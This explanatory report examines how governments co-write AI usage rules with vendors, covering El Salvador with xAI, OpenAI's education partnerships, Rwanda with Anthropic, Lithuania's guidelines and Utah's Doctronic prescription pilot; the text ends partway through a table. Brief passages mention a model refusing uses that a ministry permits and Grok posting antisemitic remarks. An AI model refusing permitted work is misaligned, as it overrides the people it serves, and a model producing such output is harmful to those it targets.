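# When governments co-write usage rules with the company whose product they govern

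## What it means for a company to co-write the rules for its own product

A government that brings an AI product into schools, clinics or offices needs usage rules that set out who may use the product, for what, with which checks, and who answers for errors. Governments often write these rules with the vendor, the company that makes or sells the product. The vendor usually knows the product better than any official does, but it also gains when more people use it.

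In December 2025, for example, El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, announced a partnership with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to bring AI into more than 5,000 public schools (Associated Press, *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI*, 2025). xAI (2025) promised to supply its chatbot, Grok, to over a million pupils within two years, and to work with the government on "frameworks to guide responsible AI use in classrooms globally". AI Spectrum India carried what appears to be a longer version of the announcement, in which the partners would also establish "governance, auditing, and safety frameworks". Under that version, xAI would help write the classroom rules for its own chatbot and help decide how the chatbot is audited. xAI's announcement gives no detail on who would draft these frameworks or have the final say on them.

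### Five places where a usage rule can sit

A usage rule can appear in a statute, guidance from a government agency, a contract, the vendor's acceptable-use policy (its list of permitted and forbidden uses), or the behaviour the vendor trains into the model. The same wording could appear in several of these, but who can change it depends on where it appears.

A company can lobby to change a statute that governs its product, but only a legislature can amend it. Estonia's AI Leap programme gives upper secondary schools a learning app that runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education product. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* describes a delay of a few months because the rules on minors' data were not ready, while the education ministry worked on a new provision for the schools act. In *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement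 for schools*, Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation behind the programme, told Thian that a recent law treats a pupil's chats with AI as private correspondence. Teachers cannot read them without the pupil's explicit consent.

Guidance is easier to change, since a ministry can usually issue or withdraw it without a vote in parliament. Singapore's education ministry wrote in a letter to The Straits Times' *Forum* (2026) that younger children learn from print first and that teachers may deliberately withhold AI where a lesson calls for it. The United Arab Emirates' ministry lists 12 classroom tools by name, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Ata's *From ChatGPT to Canva* (2026). Telling schools not to use a product is also a usage rule, and a British minister took roughly that position on AI chatbots in November 2026, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools,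 says minister* (2026).

Changing a contract normally requires both sides' consent, but standard terms often let the company make changes alone. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, offered to American schools, Anthropic can update the terms by posting the new version 30 days ahead, while other amendments need both parties' signatures. The terms also allocate much of the responsibility for errors. The school must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them, and for most claims each side's liability is capped at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. One clause provides that neither party counts as the drafter. Such clauses are meant to stop courts from reading ambiguous terms against the party that wrote them, as courts often do.

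The same contract binds schools to the company's acceptable-use policy, which the company alone writes and amends. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a rule on education that many ministries might have written themselves. If the model recommends a finding of academic misconduct, or a grade in an exam that decides graduation, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it, and the pupil must be told that AI played a part. Anthropic's staff monitor compliance and can suspend a customer's access. The company may agree different restrictions with certain government customers if the restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment".

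Trained behaviour includes what the model refuses to do. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor developers, the organisations that build products on the model, can override its hard rules, but that an instruction can change its defaults. Outsiders can send feedback, but people inside OpenAI approve the final text. The company also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for its model, but notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The legal scholar Yuval Shany objected, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that the document says little about how it is used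 in training and covers the company's more specific guidelines only briefly. A ministry can read either document to learn what the company intends, but it has to test the model to learn what it does.

Governments can have some influence over how a model behaves. In Estonia, researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI so that the school app asks pupils questions rather than just giving them answers. The foundation's team also refines the system instructions, the text that guides the model in every conversation. These instructions cannot override the vendor's hard rules, and the vendor can still retrain the model.

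If a ministry sets no rule on a use of AI, such as marking, the vendor's policy and the model's behavior determine what teachers can do. A ministry may also allow a use that the model refuses, and the refusal then takes effect in every classroom without anyone enforcing it.

### From supplying facts to deciding alone

Vendors take part in rule-writing to different degrees. Suppose a ministry publishes this sentence in its guidance: "Teachers may use the assistant to suggest marks for essays if they read each essay before recording the mark."

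| What the vendor does | How the sentence comes about |
|---|---|
| Supplies facts | An official asks how often the assistant's marks differ from teachers' marks. The company sends its test results, and the official writes the sentence. |
| Comments on a draft | The official's draft requires teachers to mark each essay before they see the assistant's suggestion. The company objects that this would save no time. The official gives way and writes the sentence. |
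| Drafts text | The company sends a template that contains the sentence. The official adds the ministry's logo and publishes it. |
| Approves text jointly | A committee of officials and company staff agrees on the sentence. Neither side can change it without the other. |
| Decides alone | The company puts the sentence in its acceptable-use policy, and the ministry copies it into the guidance with a note that the policy prevails. The company can drop the condition next month. |

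A parent who reads the guidance cannot tell which of these happened. The sentence is not a bad rule just because a company drafted it. The table ranks formal power over the text, which is not quite the same as influence. In the example, the company weakened the rule more by commenting on it than it might have by supplying a template that an attentive official then rewrote.

A company co-writes the rules for its own product when it drafts the text or shares the decision on it with the government. Only providing information or comments does not count, however persuasive they are. If the company decides on the text alone, the government can only accept or reject it.

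A government has good reasons to work closely with a vendor. Visak told Thian that a chatbot for Estonian pupils in distress should point them to the emergency number 112 and to local youth services, not to the American 911, and that his foundation is pressing its partners on such points. A ministry that had little contact with the company would find such changes hard to arrange. Visak also argues that if the state does not steer, the market will. These are much weaker arguments for joint control of the text, because an official can obtain facts and technical changes from a company without giving it a veto.

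One recent case doesn't fit well in any of the rows. In its account of its work with partner countries, OpenAI (2026) reported that a team in Slovakia's education ministry used the company's AI agents to draft revised professional standards for teachers, cutting months of work to hours. The ministry links these standards to its national framework for AI skills. A vendor's product produced the first draft of a public standard, even if no OpenAI employee wrote any of it.

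### The government as buyer, regulator and promoter

The government seldom has a single aim either. As a buyer, it wants a product that works, at a fair price and without interruption. As a regulator, it has to protect pupils or patients, and must be ready to restrict the product or stop its use. Many governments also promote AI, and in that role they want it adopted quickly and visibly.

Suppose that halfway through the school year a test shows that the chatbot invents historical sources. The regulator would suspend it until the company fixes the fault. The purchasing office has paid for the full year and has no substitute ready. The president's office has said publicly that the country leads in AI education. Even if all these officials are honest, they will want the guidance to say different things. If one ministry holds all the roles, it settles the disagreement internally, and outsiders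 see only the result.

The Salvadoran announcement shows how the roles can merge. Bukele called his country "a testbed for innovation" in the same document in which his government agreed to share the work on rules for responsible use. In the Emirates, the government has joined OpenAI's programme for partner countries, and its ministry lists ChatGPT for classrooms. The list also includes Falcon, a model from an Abu Dhabi government research institute, so the state has approved a product of its own. None of this proves favouritism, and the list includes rival products.

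Estonia divides the roles somewhat more. The state and private funders each pay half of the programme's cost, the education ministry leads it, and a separate data protection agency oversees it. But the buyer's position can still weaken over time. The Estonian Human Development Report's *Estonia's education system in the winds of technological and legal change* (2026) calls for an end to the current alignment with the interests of large corporations. It also warns of vendor lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier once schools depend on its product. Lock-in makes it harder for a regulator in the same government to ban the product, because a ban would disrupt the schools the regulator is trying to protect.

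### Conflict of interest as a situation

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter on American medicine, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence a judgment about a primary interest, such as patients' welfare. Standard definitions like this one are narrower than the accusation people often hear in the term. The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so finding one is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". The secondary interest may be entirely legitimate, as a company's interest in sales is.

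The OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly defines a public official's conflict of interest as one in which private interests could improperly influence the official's duties. When those interests have in fact compromised the duties, the OECD prefers to speak of misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption. Its guidelines also mention regulators that grow too close to the businesses they supervise. The OECD has warned that unmanaged conflicts of interest can lead to private interests capturing the policy process, a danger that economists and political scientists study as regulatory capture.

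The two definitions cover different people in a co-writing arrangement. The OECD's applies to an official who hopes for a job at the vendor, but not obviously to the vendor's employees, who hold no public office. The National Academies' definition applies to those employees once they make a judgment owed to the public. When a company comments on a draft, it speaks openly for itself and the official still makes the judgment. When its staff draft or approve the rule, they do part of the official's job while their employer has a stake in the outcome.

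Companies can argue that people should judge a rule by its text rather than by the motives behind it. The National Academies' committee considered a similar argument from doctors and rejected it, partly because most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may do so only after the harm is done. The argument is stronger for a published rule than for a prescription because anyone can read the rule, but readers still cannot see any stricter wording that was left out of the draft.

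### Four questions for every case

Arrangements can be compared by asking who wrote the first draft, who can amend it, who checks compliance, and who can see the text. For an American school on Anthropic's standard terms, Anthropic wrote the terms, can amend them with notice, and monitors compliance with its usage policy. Anyone can read the terms and the policy. The public announcement of the El Salvador arrangement includes none of this information.

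Even when a programme is fairly open, it can be hard to tell whether the checks on it are independent. AI Leap has published an overview of an independent risk analysis by the Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu. Other researchers at the university helped to tailor the app, and the university is working with OpenAI on a study of its effects. An evaluator is independent if its conclusions do not depend on the vendor, and sharing a university with the vendor's research partners does not by itself make it dependent. The centre may well be independent of both projects, but a reader would want to know how. OpenAI has advised governments to secure independent evaluation that the supplier cannot refuse, according to a Korean summary of its November 2026 education report, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026).

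How firmly anyone can answer the four questions depends on the evidence. Partnership announcements show what the parties chose to publicise, but seldom who drafted what. Their figures also need careful reading. In May 2026 OpenAI cited satisfaction surveys and 1.5 million prompts from Kazakhstan's teachers as signs of "positive impact", but by November, according to the Korean summary, it was telling governments that usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. A signed agreement published in full establishes what each party owes and who may amend the terms, but not how the parties bargained or whether they comply. Contracts disclosed through a lawsuit can contain terms that neither side meant to publish, but they may not be typical, because somebody went to court over them.

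Official guidance that credits a supplier proves that the supplier took part, but usually doesn't show which sentences it contributed. Studies of industry influence can find patterns across many decisions, but they rarely establish how a particular rule would have read without the company's involvement. Other industries have a longer record, including harms that took decades to surface, but how useful that record is depends on how closely their products and regulators resemble those in AI. Conflict-of-interest law shows which safeguards governments have thought necessary. Experiments can test whether a safeguard changes behaviour, but they mostly study individuals in simplified settings, which are very different from a ministry negotiating with a company over several years.

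## What the published partnerships with education and health ministries say

The public knows these partnerships mostly through announcements. Many announcements summarise a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intended cooperation that usually has no legal force and often involves no payment. Only a few words in each concern who will write the usage rules, so the exact wording matters. The company is only offering advice if it promises to "share best practices", but it has a part in the decision if it promises to "establish" frameworks jointly.

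### A promise of joint rules in El Salvador

El Salvador's deal with xAI comes closest to co-writing, but how close depends on the version of the statement. xAI published a short announcement in December 2025, AI Spectrum India published a longer text, and the Salvadoran outlet Dinero published one in Spanish, *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*.

| Version | What xAI and El Salvador will produce | Where it should apply |
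|---|---|---|
| xAI | "methodologies, datasets, and frameworks" | Classrooms "globally" |
| AI Spectrum India | "regulatory practices", and frameworks for governance, auditing and safety | Practices: AI in education worldwide. Frameworks: classrooms |
| Dinero | "lineamientos regulatorios" (regulatory guidelines), and the same three kinds of framework | Guidelines: a reference for other countries. Frameworks: classrooms |

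In both longer versions, xAI and El Salvador are co-developers. The Spanish word *lineamientos* suggests written instructions more clearly than "practices" does. Either xAI omitted the words on regulation and auditing from its own version, or someone added them to the others. The Presidency of El Salvador also posted a notice of the deal, with a summary about personalised tutoring. None of the three versions in the table names the ministry that would act for the state.

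The partners also want to export the result. Rules for Salvadoran pupils have to fit Salvadoran law and lessons, but if xAI hopes other countries will adopt them, it has a reason to prefer wording that helps it sell Grok elsewhere. xAI ended its announcement with an email address for other interested governments.

Teachers will use xAI's tools for lesson planning and grading, according to Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan*, so the rules will have to cover more than tutoring. The Associated Press noted in its report on the deal that Grok had earlier posted antisemitic remarks. Whoever defines an audit decides whether it tests for such output or covers only how often the service fails. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) noted that xAI did not explain the technical details at the time.

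El Salvador has a public body that could set and check such rules without the vendor. Its AI law created a National Artificial Intelligence Agency with the power to regulate and supervise, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's country guide, *El Salvador*. In August 2026 the agency was operating and had an Instagram profile and a Facebook page but no website. The agency does not appear in any of the three versions of the statement.

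*El Salvador, xAI Set Two-Year Rollout of Grok Tutors*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reported that Salvadoran unions and civil-society groups asked for transparent oversight and data safeguards. The summary is weak evidence of what they wanted in detail. It also listed audits and data protection among the matters the partners had yet to explain.

### What reached Salvadoran schools

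On 30 August 2026 Musk wrote on X, "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador". He was sharing an interview in which Jen Kha, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the country had brought Grok into its schools for free. Bukele replied that there would be great news within a week, according to Martínez's *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (2026).

Bukele announced in early September that pupils at 171 pilot schools had scored close to the German and Swedish averages for reading, mathematics and science in PISA 2022, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). The pupils had taken PISA for Schools, a version that compares individual schools with international results. Bukele added that the programme had already spread to more than 1,000 schools and would reach every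 public school within 18 months.

These results are weak evidence about Grok. Two other companies, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, also supply AI tools for the reform, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026). The pilot had run for just over a year, and the wider reform began with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). The pilot and the reform therefore both started before the xAI deal.

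Bukele conceded much of this after critics questioned the figures. He wrote in posts that the 1,198 pupils tested did not represent the national average (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). The pilot schools had basic infrastructure, internet access and communities willing to take part. He also wrote that the gains could not come from AI tutors alone, because the pilot included teacher training and other support. Musk's post did not include any of these qualifications.

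The World Bank provides some outside scrutiny. It warned that the scores describe the pilot schools, not the whole system, and pointed to the national PISA results due on 8 September for a wider picture, as Minero reported. But the bank also backs the reform, so it has a stake in good results. In March 2026 it approved a programme for grades 2 to 11 that includes wider use of technology in schools (World Bank, 2026).

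The rules have received much less publicity than the scores. By the autumn of 2026 neither xAI nor the government appears to have published the promised frameworks, although the programme was running in about 1,000 schools. The government's wider stance may help explain this. *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (Global Voices, 2026) compares the xAI deal with a 2023 agreement under which Google supports the digital transformation of the country's public sector. It also describes how an official promoted an AI conference for people who do not want to be "left behind in regulatory stagnation". A government that promotes itself this way may not want to write restrictive rules soon, whether alone or with a vendor.

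### What OpenAI offers education ministries

OpenAI launched Education for Countries in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The first members were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's conference of university rectors. Singapore joined in May. OpenAI offers members its tools, teacher training with certificates, joint research on learning, and a network of partners who "help shape responsible approaches to AI in education". The quoted phrase is the closest the offer comes to rule-writing, and it could cover anything from a conference talk to a draft regulation. It gives OpenAI no stated right to draft or approve a text.

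Slovakia's education ministry has a more ambitious view of membership. Its website on AI in schools, ai.iedu.sk, lists the chance to "contribute to responsible rules for AI use in schools" among the benefits. The wording describes the ministry as a contributor, but it is unclear whose rules these would be. The ministry still issues its own guidance, including guidelines on AI and mental health in March 2026.

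The Greek memorandum of September 2025 is more specific. OpenAI will "co-design" the courses for teachers, give technical help and "share best practices" on using its product safely and well in lessons (OpenAI, 2025). The Onassis Foundation, a private charity, manages the daily work. A joint task force oversees the pilot, with members from the prime minister's office, the education ministry and the foundation. The published list of members does not include OpenAI, though it may be incomplete. On these terms, the company advises on usage and shares control only of the training.

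Training can still settle questions that no rule covers. Suppose a teacher asks whether she may paste an essay with the pupil's name on it into ChatGPT. If the ministry has no rule on this, the answer she hears in the course, which OpenAI helped to design, becomes the rule in practice. The ministry could prevent this by writing its rules first and requiring the trainers to teach them. The pilot is small enough to allow this, covering 20 public secondary schools according to Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights organisation.

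### A vendor that helps to measure its own product

Estonia's first agreement with OpenAI gave the company no role in writing rules. In February 2025, OpenAI promised to supply ChatGPT Edu, technical support and "knowledge-sharing" on uses such as lesson planning and feedback (OpenAI, 2025). The national programme, AI Leap, was to provide the framework for using AI in lessons. On the scale of involvement, this counts as supplying a product and facts about it.

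OpenAI may instead gain influence through research. It is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to study how AI affects the learning of 20,000 students over time. The company expects such research to "inform local policy" and the design of its own products. By May 2026 OpenAI was describing its deployments as research partnerships that use its own set of measures, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite.

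The choice of measures can make the evidence favour the product, and so shape a later rule, without anyone falsifying anything. Suppose the ministry has to decide whether 16-year-olds may use the chatbot for homework. If the study tracks marks over a school year but not how well pupils write without help, the ministry will have good evidence about marks but none about unaided writing.

There are good reasons to involve the vendor anyway. OpenAI holds the records of how pupils use its product, which outside researchers could hardly collect themselves. Two universities with reputations to protect are taking part, and the company has committed to publishing the findings. AI Leap's head, Visak, has said the programme is studying risks as well as benefits. But OpenAI has not said in its announcements who chose the measures, who holds the data or whether the universities can publish without its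 approval.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Edu reached just over 20,000 Estonian school students, roughly as many as the study is meant to cover. If the study includes nearly every pupil who has the product, the researchers will need to find a comparison group elsewhere, perhaps among earlier year groups or pupils who rarely use it. Either would be a weaker comparison than one created by assigning access at random.

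### Memoranda that leave the rules to the state

Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic on 17 February 2026, covering education, health and public administration. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation's account, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, describes tools, training and technical support under "strong country ownership". Anthropic likewise wrote of "local autonomy over how new technologies are introduced". The company will give government developers access to its model, Claude, and its programming tool, Claude Code. The memorandum also incorporates an earlier deal that included 2,000 Claude licences for educators. Neither account mentions a role for Anthropic in drafting usage rules.

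Officials told The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, that the ICT ministry would coordinate deployment so that every application complies with national regulations and data protection policies. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's principles on responsible AI would guide the work. Rwanda's institutions may therefore have to follow both the state's rules and the company's usage policy. Neither partner has announced whether Rwanda asked for any of the exceptions Anthropic can grant to governments.

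Anthropic will support the health ministry's efforts to eliminate cervical cancer and to reduce malaria and maternal deaths. The partners have not announced whether a nurse may act on Claude's advice, or who is accountable for mistakes. They may settle these questions while they build the software, since Elizabeth Kelly, who heads the Anthropic team responsible, told the newspaper that specific applications would be developed "hand in hand with government teams". For example, a malaria tool might show its suggestion only after the nurse has entered her own diagnosis. That design would be a usage rule built into the software. If Anthropic's engineers help make that choice, they come close to co-writing the rules, even if they have no part in writing official guidance.

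The memorandum sets no fixed numerical targets. Kelly said Rwanda's own development benchmarks would be the measure of success. The state therefore chooses how to measure success, but it will be hard to separate Anthropic's contribution from everything else that affects malaria or maternal deaths.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, wants to build a version of its Gemini chatbot for teachers that is "grounded in the national curriculum for England", which the state sets, according to Tes' *Google seeks to develop chatbot for teachers* (2025). The science and technology department published the plan as part of a memorandum with the company, and Tes understood that no public money would go into it. The plan gives Google no stated role in usage rules. The education department had already issued guidance telling teachers to check AI output for accuracy, and England also has product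 safety standards for AI in schools.

Google would still have to interpret the curriculum, which the government is rewriting. Where the new text is vague about what to teach, the chatbot's lesson plans will follow Google's interpretation unless officials or teachers correct it. Oak National Academy, a public body that supplies lesson materials, already offers teachers an alternative AI lesson assistant, Aila. Oak's interim chief executive, John Roberts, welcomed Google's plan and said developers could train their models on Oak's content.

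The memorandum did not stop a British minister from advising schools against AI chatbots eleven months later.

### Industry associations in Lithuania's guidelines

Lithuania started with rules rather than a partnership with one company. *Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed* (2026), from Lithuania's Ministry of Education, Science and Sport, presents guidelines for schools produced by a group within the ministry. The guidelines are much more concrete than anything in the partnership announcements. Under them, each head teacher should approve a list of permitted tools. A tool cannot go on the list if it uses emotion recognition or biometric tracking, or if nobody has declared it compliant with data protection rules. Pupils should use AI only with the teacher's permission and should mark the text it generated.

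However, the 14 bodies that the ministry credits with preparing the guidelines include three industry associations: Infobalt (technology), EdTech Lithuania (education technology) and Unicorns LT (start-ups). The national student union and associations of teachers and school heads are also on the list. The case only partly fits the definition of co-writing, because associations that presumably represent vendors helped to write rules for products like theirs, but no single vendor helped to write rules for its own product.

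This evidence of industry involvement in a rule is stronger than any from Greece or Rwanda because the ministry published the list of contributors along with the guidelines, but it does not show that Lithuanian companies have more influence. Because teachers, pupils and several public agencies also took part, an association would probably have struggled to push through a clause that served only its members. Readers can also judge the guidelines for themselves, and the limits on which tools a school may list restrict what companies can sell.

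EdTech Lithuania, an industry body, may influence how schools apply the guidelines as well as what they contain, because it trained a virtual assistant that helps heads judge the suitability, risk and safety of AI tools. The ministry advises heads to treat the assistant's answers critically. The National Agency for Education, another of the 14 contributors, is also a buyer. It added Microsoft's Copilot Chat to the software licences for 330,000 pupils and more than 20,000 teachers.

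Buying a product does not necessarily determine which one teachers use. In a survey for the ministry, 95% of the teachers who used AI used ChatGPT, and 18% used Copilot. The guidelines are voluntary, and only about 4% of schools had an AI policy when the ministry asked, which leaves much to the vendors' own terms.

### The ministries' reasons

Governments give several reasons for these deals. According to Digital Watch, Salvadoran education officials said xAI's technology could reduce inequalities in learning. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, argued that AI had permanently changed the world and that schools had to adapt, as they had in the 1990s when a national programme brought them computers. Slovakia's education minister, Tomáš Drucker, wanted future teachers to become competent and confident with AI, and his ministry secured 20,000 licences for the faculties that train them. Paula Ingabire,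 Rwanda's ICT minister, wanted AI services that work at national scale and suit local conditions.

Cost probably matters too. Kha described Grok as free for Salvadoran schools, and Slovak trainee teachers pay nothing for ChatGPT. Free access appeals to a ministry with a small budget, but it may mean the ministry never holds a tender, in which it could have set conditions and compared rival products.

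These are reasons to want a product or the training that comes with it, but they do not explain why the vendor should help write the rules. A ministry could argue that officials who barely know a product will write unworkable rules for it, but that argument does not appear in the announcements. The closest thing to a justification in them is an appeal to national standing. In the longer Salvadoran statement, joint development raises the country "from technology adopter to technology architect". Slovakia's ministry similarly wants to shape the future of education and not just react to it.

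That ambition is reasonable for a small country, which a large vendor might otherwise ignore. The vendor also benefits, because rules published under one government's name are easier to recommend to the next.

### What the signed texts would add

Announcements can overstate or understate a vendor's role in writing rules. The word "co-developers" makes both El Salvador and xAI look good, but the two may never have drafted any rules together. The announcements from Greece and Rwanda don't mention rule-writing, which is only weak evidence that the vendor has no part in it, since a press office has little reason to mention a clause on who approves guidance.

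The Rwandan ministry's and Anthropic's accounts agree on the main points of their memorandum, which makes it less likely that either invented them. But both worked on the announcement of their shared project, and Ingabire's statement appears in both accounts in slightly different words. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than a report from someone with no stake in the project.

The signed texts could show whether a vendor may approve guidance, who holds the data from pupils' chats and how either side can withdraw. They are often unpublished, and requests for them do not always succeed. On 30 March 2026, 22 organisations and experts asked Greece's education minister for official information about the OpenAI programmes in an open letter, which Homo Digitalis published as *22 Civil Society Organizations & Experts Raise Questions About OpenAI’s Entry*. They complained that the ministry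 had announced the memorandum without first openly consulting teachers, students or parents. Homo Digitalis had already formally requested the documents, but the ministry had not replied.

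## Utah's agreement with Doctronic on AI prescription renewals

Utah has published on its website the kind of document that Homo Digitalis requested from the Greek ministry. Doctronic offers chatbot health advice and video visits with doctors, and an agreement with the state lets its AI renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the state's legal terms, the company's proposal and a list of 192 drugs. Although it is titled a draft, it was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 by the head of the AI office, the head of the state's licensing division and Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle.

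Utah calls its arrangement with Doctronic a regulatory mitigation agreement. Such an agreement suspends specific legal requirements for one company, for a limited time and on agreed conditions. The state's AI office cannot grant one alone. The agency that regulates the activity must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic approached the state with the idea, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The public first learned of the agreement in January 2026, from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

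A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The AI compares the details with Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and symptoms. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients paid $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore.

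### What the state suspended

Under the waivers in Schedule A, the licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, a category that includes practising without a licence. The promise covers only prescription renewals and applies only while the company keeps to the agreement.

Schedule A also protects doctors. A physician who works for Doctronic can be the named prescriber on a renewal without any contact with the patient, and the division will not enforce the rules on unprofessional conduct against that physician for relying on the AI in this way. The office tells the public in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The standards still exist, but the division has already agreed not to enforce them against a physician who relies on the AI this way, even if a patient complains.

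### The company's proposal as a binding protocol

Schedule B is Doctronic's proposal and safety protocol, and parts of it still read like a pitch. The company calls its product "the world's best artificial intelligence health assistant" and argues that routine refills could "be subject to lower regulatory scrutiny". It names two likely firms to verify patients' identities but does not commit to either. But Section 5 of the agreement requires Doctronic to run the pilot using the methods in Schedule B.

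Binding a company to its own promises gives the state a way to enforce them, but this helps little when a promise is vague. Doctronic promised that a physician would check every renewal for the first 250 patients, and it would lose its protection from enforcement if it skipped those checks. However, the AI must also pass a case to a physician when the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", and Schedule B does not say what those thresholds are.

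The arrangement counts as co-writing because Doctronic drafted the protocol, though officials changed some of it. Several Utah doctors and pharmacists reviewed the drug list before the launch, and the company removed the drugs they considered too risky. The office says in its FAQ that a company can only propose safety benchmarks, which regulators must approve. The agreement classifies Doctronic's application as a protected record, so outsiders can't easily compare what the company first asked for with what it got.

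Under section 16, Doctronic's AI can meet some legal duties by following procedures the company wrote. Utah law requires telehealth providers to document a patient's relevant history and current symptoms, among other duties. The AI counts as having met several of these duties if it follows the workflow in Part 2B of Doctronic's proposal, and as having met the duty on referrals if it follows the escalation protocol in Part 3B.

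Suppose a patient takes chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salt levels, and a recent blood test at another clinic gave a worrying result. The AI asks about new conditions and recent tests, as the workflow requires, but the patient forgets to mention the result, and the AI renews the drug. A regulator would normally ask whether the history was good enough to prescribe on, but under the agreement it can only ask whether the AI followed the required steps, which it did. If those steps are too weak, the state has to change them or end the pilot, because it cannot treat the weak history as a breach of the telehealth duty.

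Clauses like this make sense because the legislature wrote the telehealth duties for people, and a company needs to know in advance what its software must do to satisfy them. But this clause makes the vendor's description of its product the test of whether the product is lawful. The same section exempts the AI from the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, although Schedule B provides for logs of every decision.

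### What the state kept

The state kept considerable powers, some of which are weaker in practice than on paper.

| Power or protection | What the agreement provides | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the protocol | The office's director can amend the proposal in writing, and the office can prescribe further safeguards. | Another clause requires both parties to sign any modification of the agreement. |
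| Ending the pilot | The office can terminate at any time and for any reason. | Doctronic can too. |
| Monthly reports | Doctronic reports renewals, refusals, agreement with physicians, complaints and a random sample of conversations. | The company compiles them, and it can report only the harms it learns of. |
| Advertising | Doctronic may not mention the agreement in promotional material or the media without written approval. | The state itself advertised the partnership. |
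| Injured patients' rights | Patients keep every legal remedy against the company. | Doctronic's own terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice. |

Utah's power to end the agreement matters most, because the state does not depend on Doctronic. If the pilot ended, patients could go back to their doctors or the telehealth services they used before.

The advertising clause fits awkwardly with how the state announced the partnership. In January, the commerce department called the partnership "groundbreaking", described Doctronic and two earlier participants as "mission-driven companies", and quoted both of Doctronic's founders. The agreement specifies that it is not an endorsement, and in April the department wrote that it does not "promote any private company". The office that has to decide whether the pilot is safe is part of the same department.

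### What rests on the company

Doctronic writes the monthly reports, and it employs or contracts the physicians who check the AI's decisions. Schedule B's section on case reviews refers only to "licensed physicians", but the clause on reporting mentions the company's "in-house licensed physicians". Fierce Healthcare also reported that the results so far come from Doctronic physicians. These reviewers are not independent, because rejecting many renewals would slow down the product of the company that pays them. They do have licences and reputations to protect, and there is no evidence that they have been lenient with the AI. Doctronic's own software also monitors the system for errors, partly by using a language model to judge every conversation.

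The state says it verifies the key figures and audits participants, and it has started an independent review of the physicians' data. A third party also attacked the system to look for weaknesses and found some that a hostile user could exploit, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

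The main evidence in the proposal is a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Expert reviewers judged the AI better in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed. Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, his co-founder and co-chief executive, wrote the study with six others. The data impressed Utah's commerce department, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

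The company's authorship is a reason for caution, but a bigger weakness is that the study tested urgent care instead of prescription renewals. Urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, and the study measured whether the AI interpreted it as the clinician did. When a patient asks for a renewal, the diagnosis is usually known. The danger is that something has changed since the last prescription, such as failing kidneys, a pregnancy or a new drug that interacts with the old one. An AI could match the clinicians in all 500 urgent cases and still be poor at noticing these changes.

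### What 250 clean cases can show

Part 3C of the proposal divides the pilot into three phases, with less review in each successive phase. A short calculation shows how much safety evidence each could provide.

Suppose physicians check *n* renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 250 renewals, this upper limit is about 3/250, or 1.2%.

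| Phase | Patients | Review | Upper limit if no serious error appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | A physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. | 1.2% |
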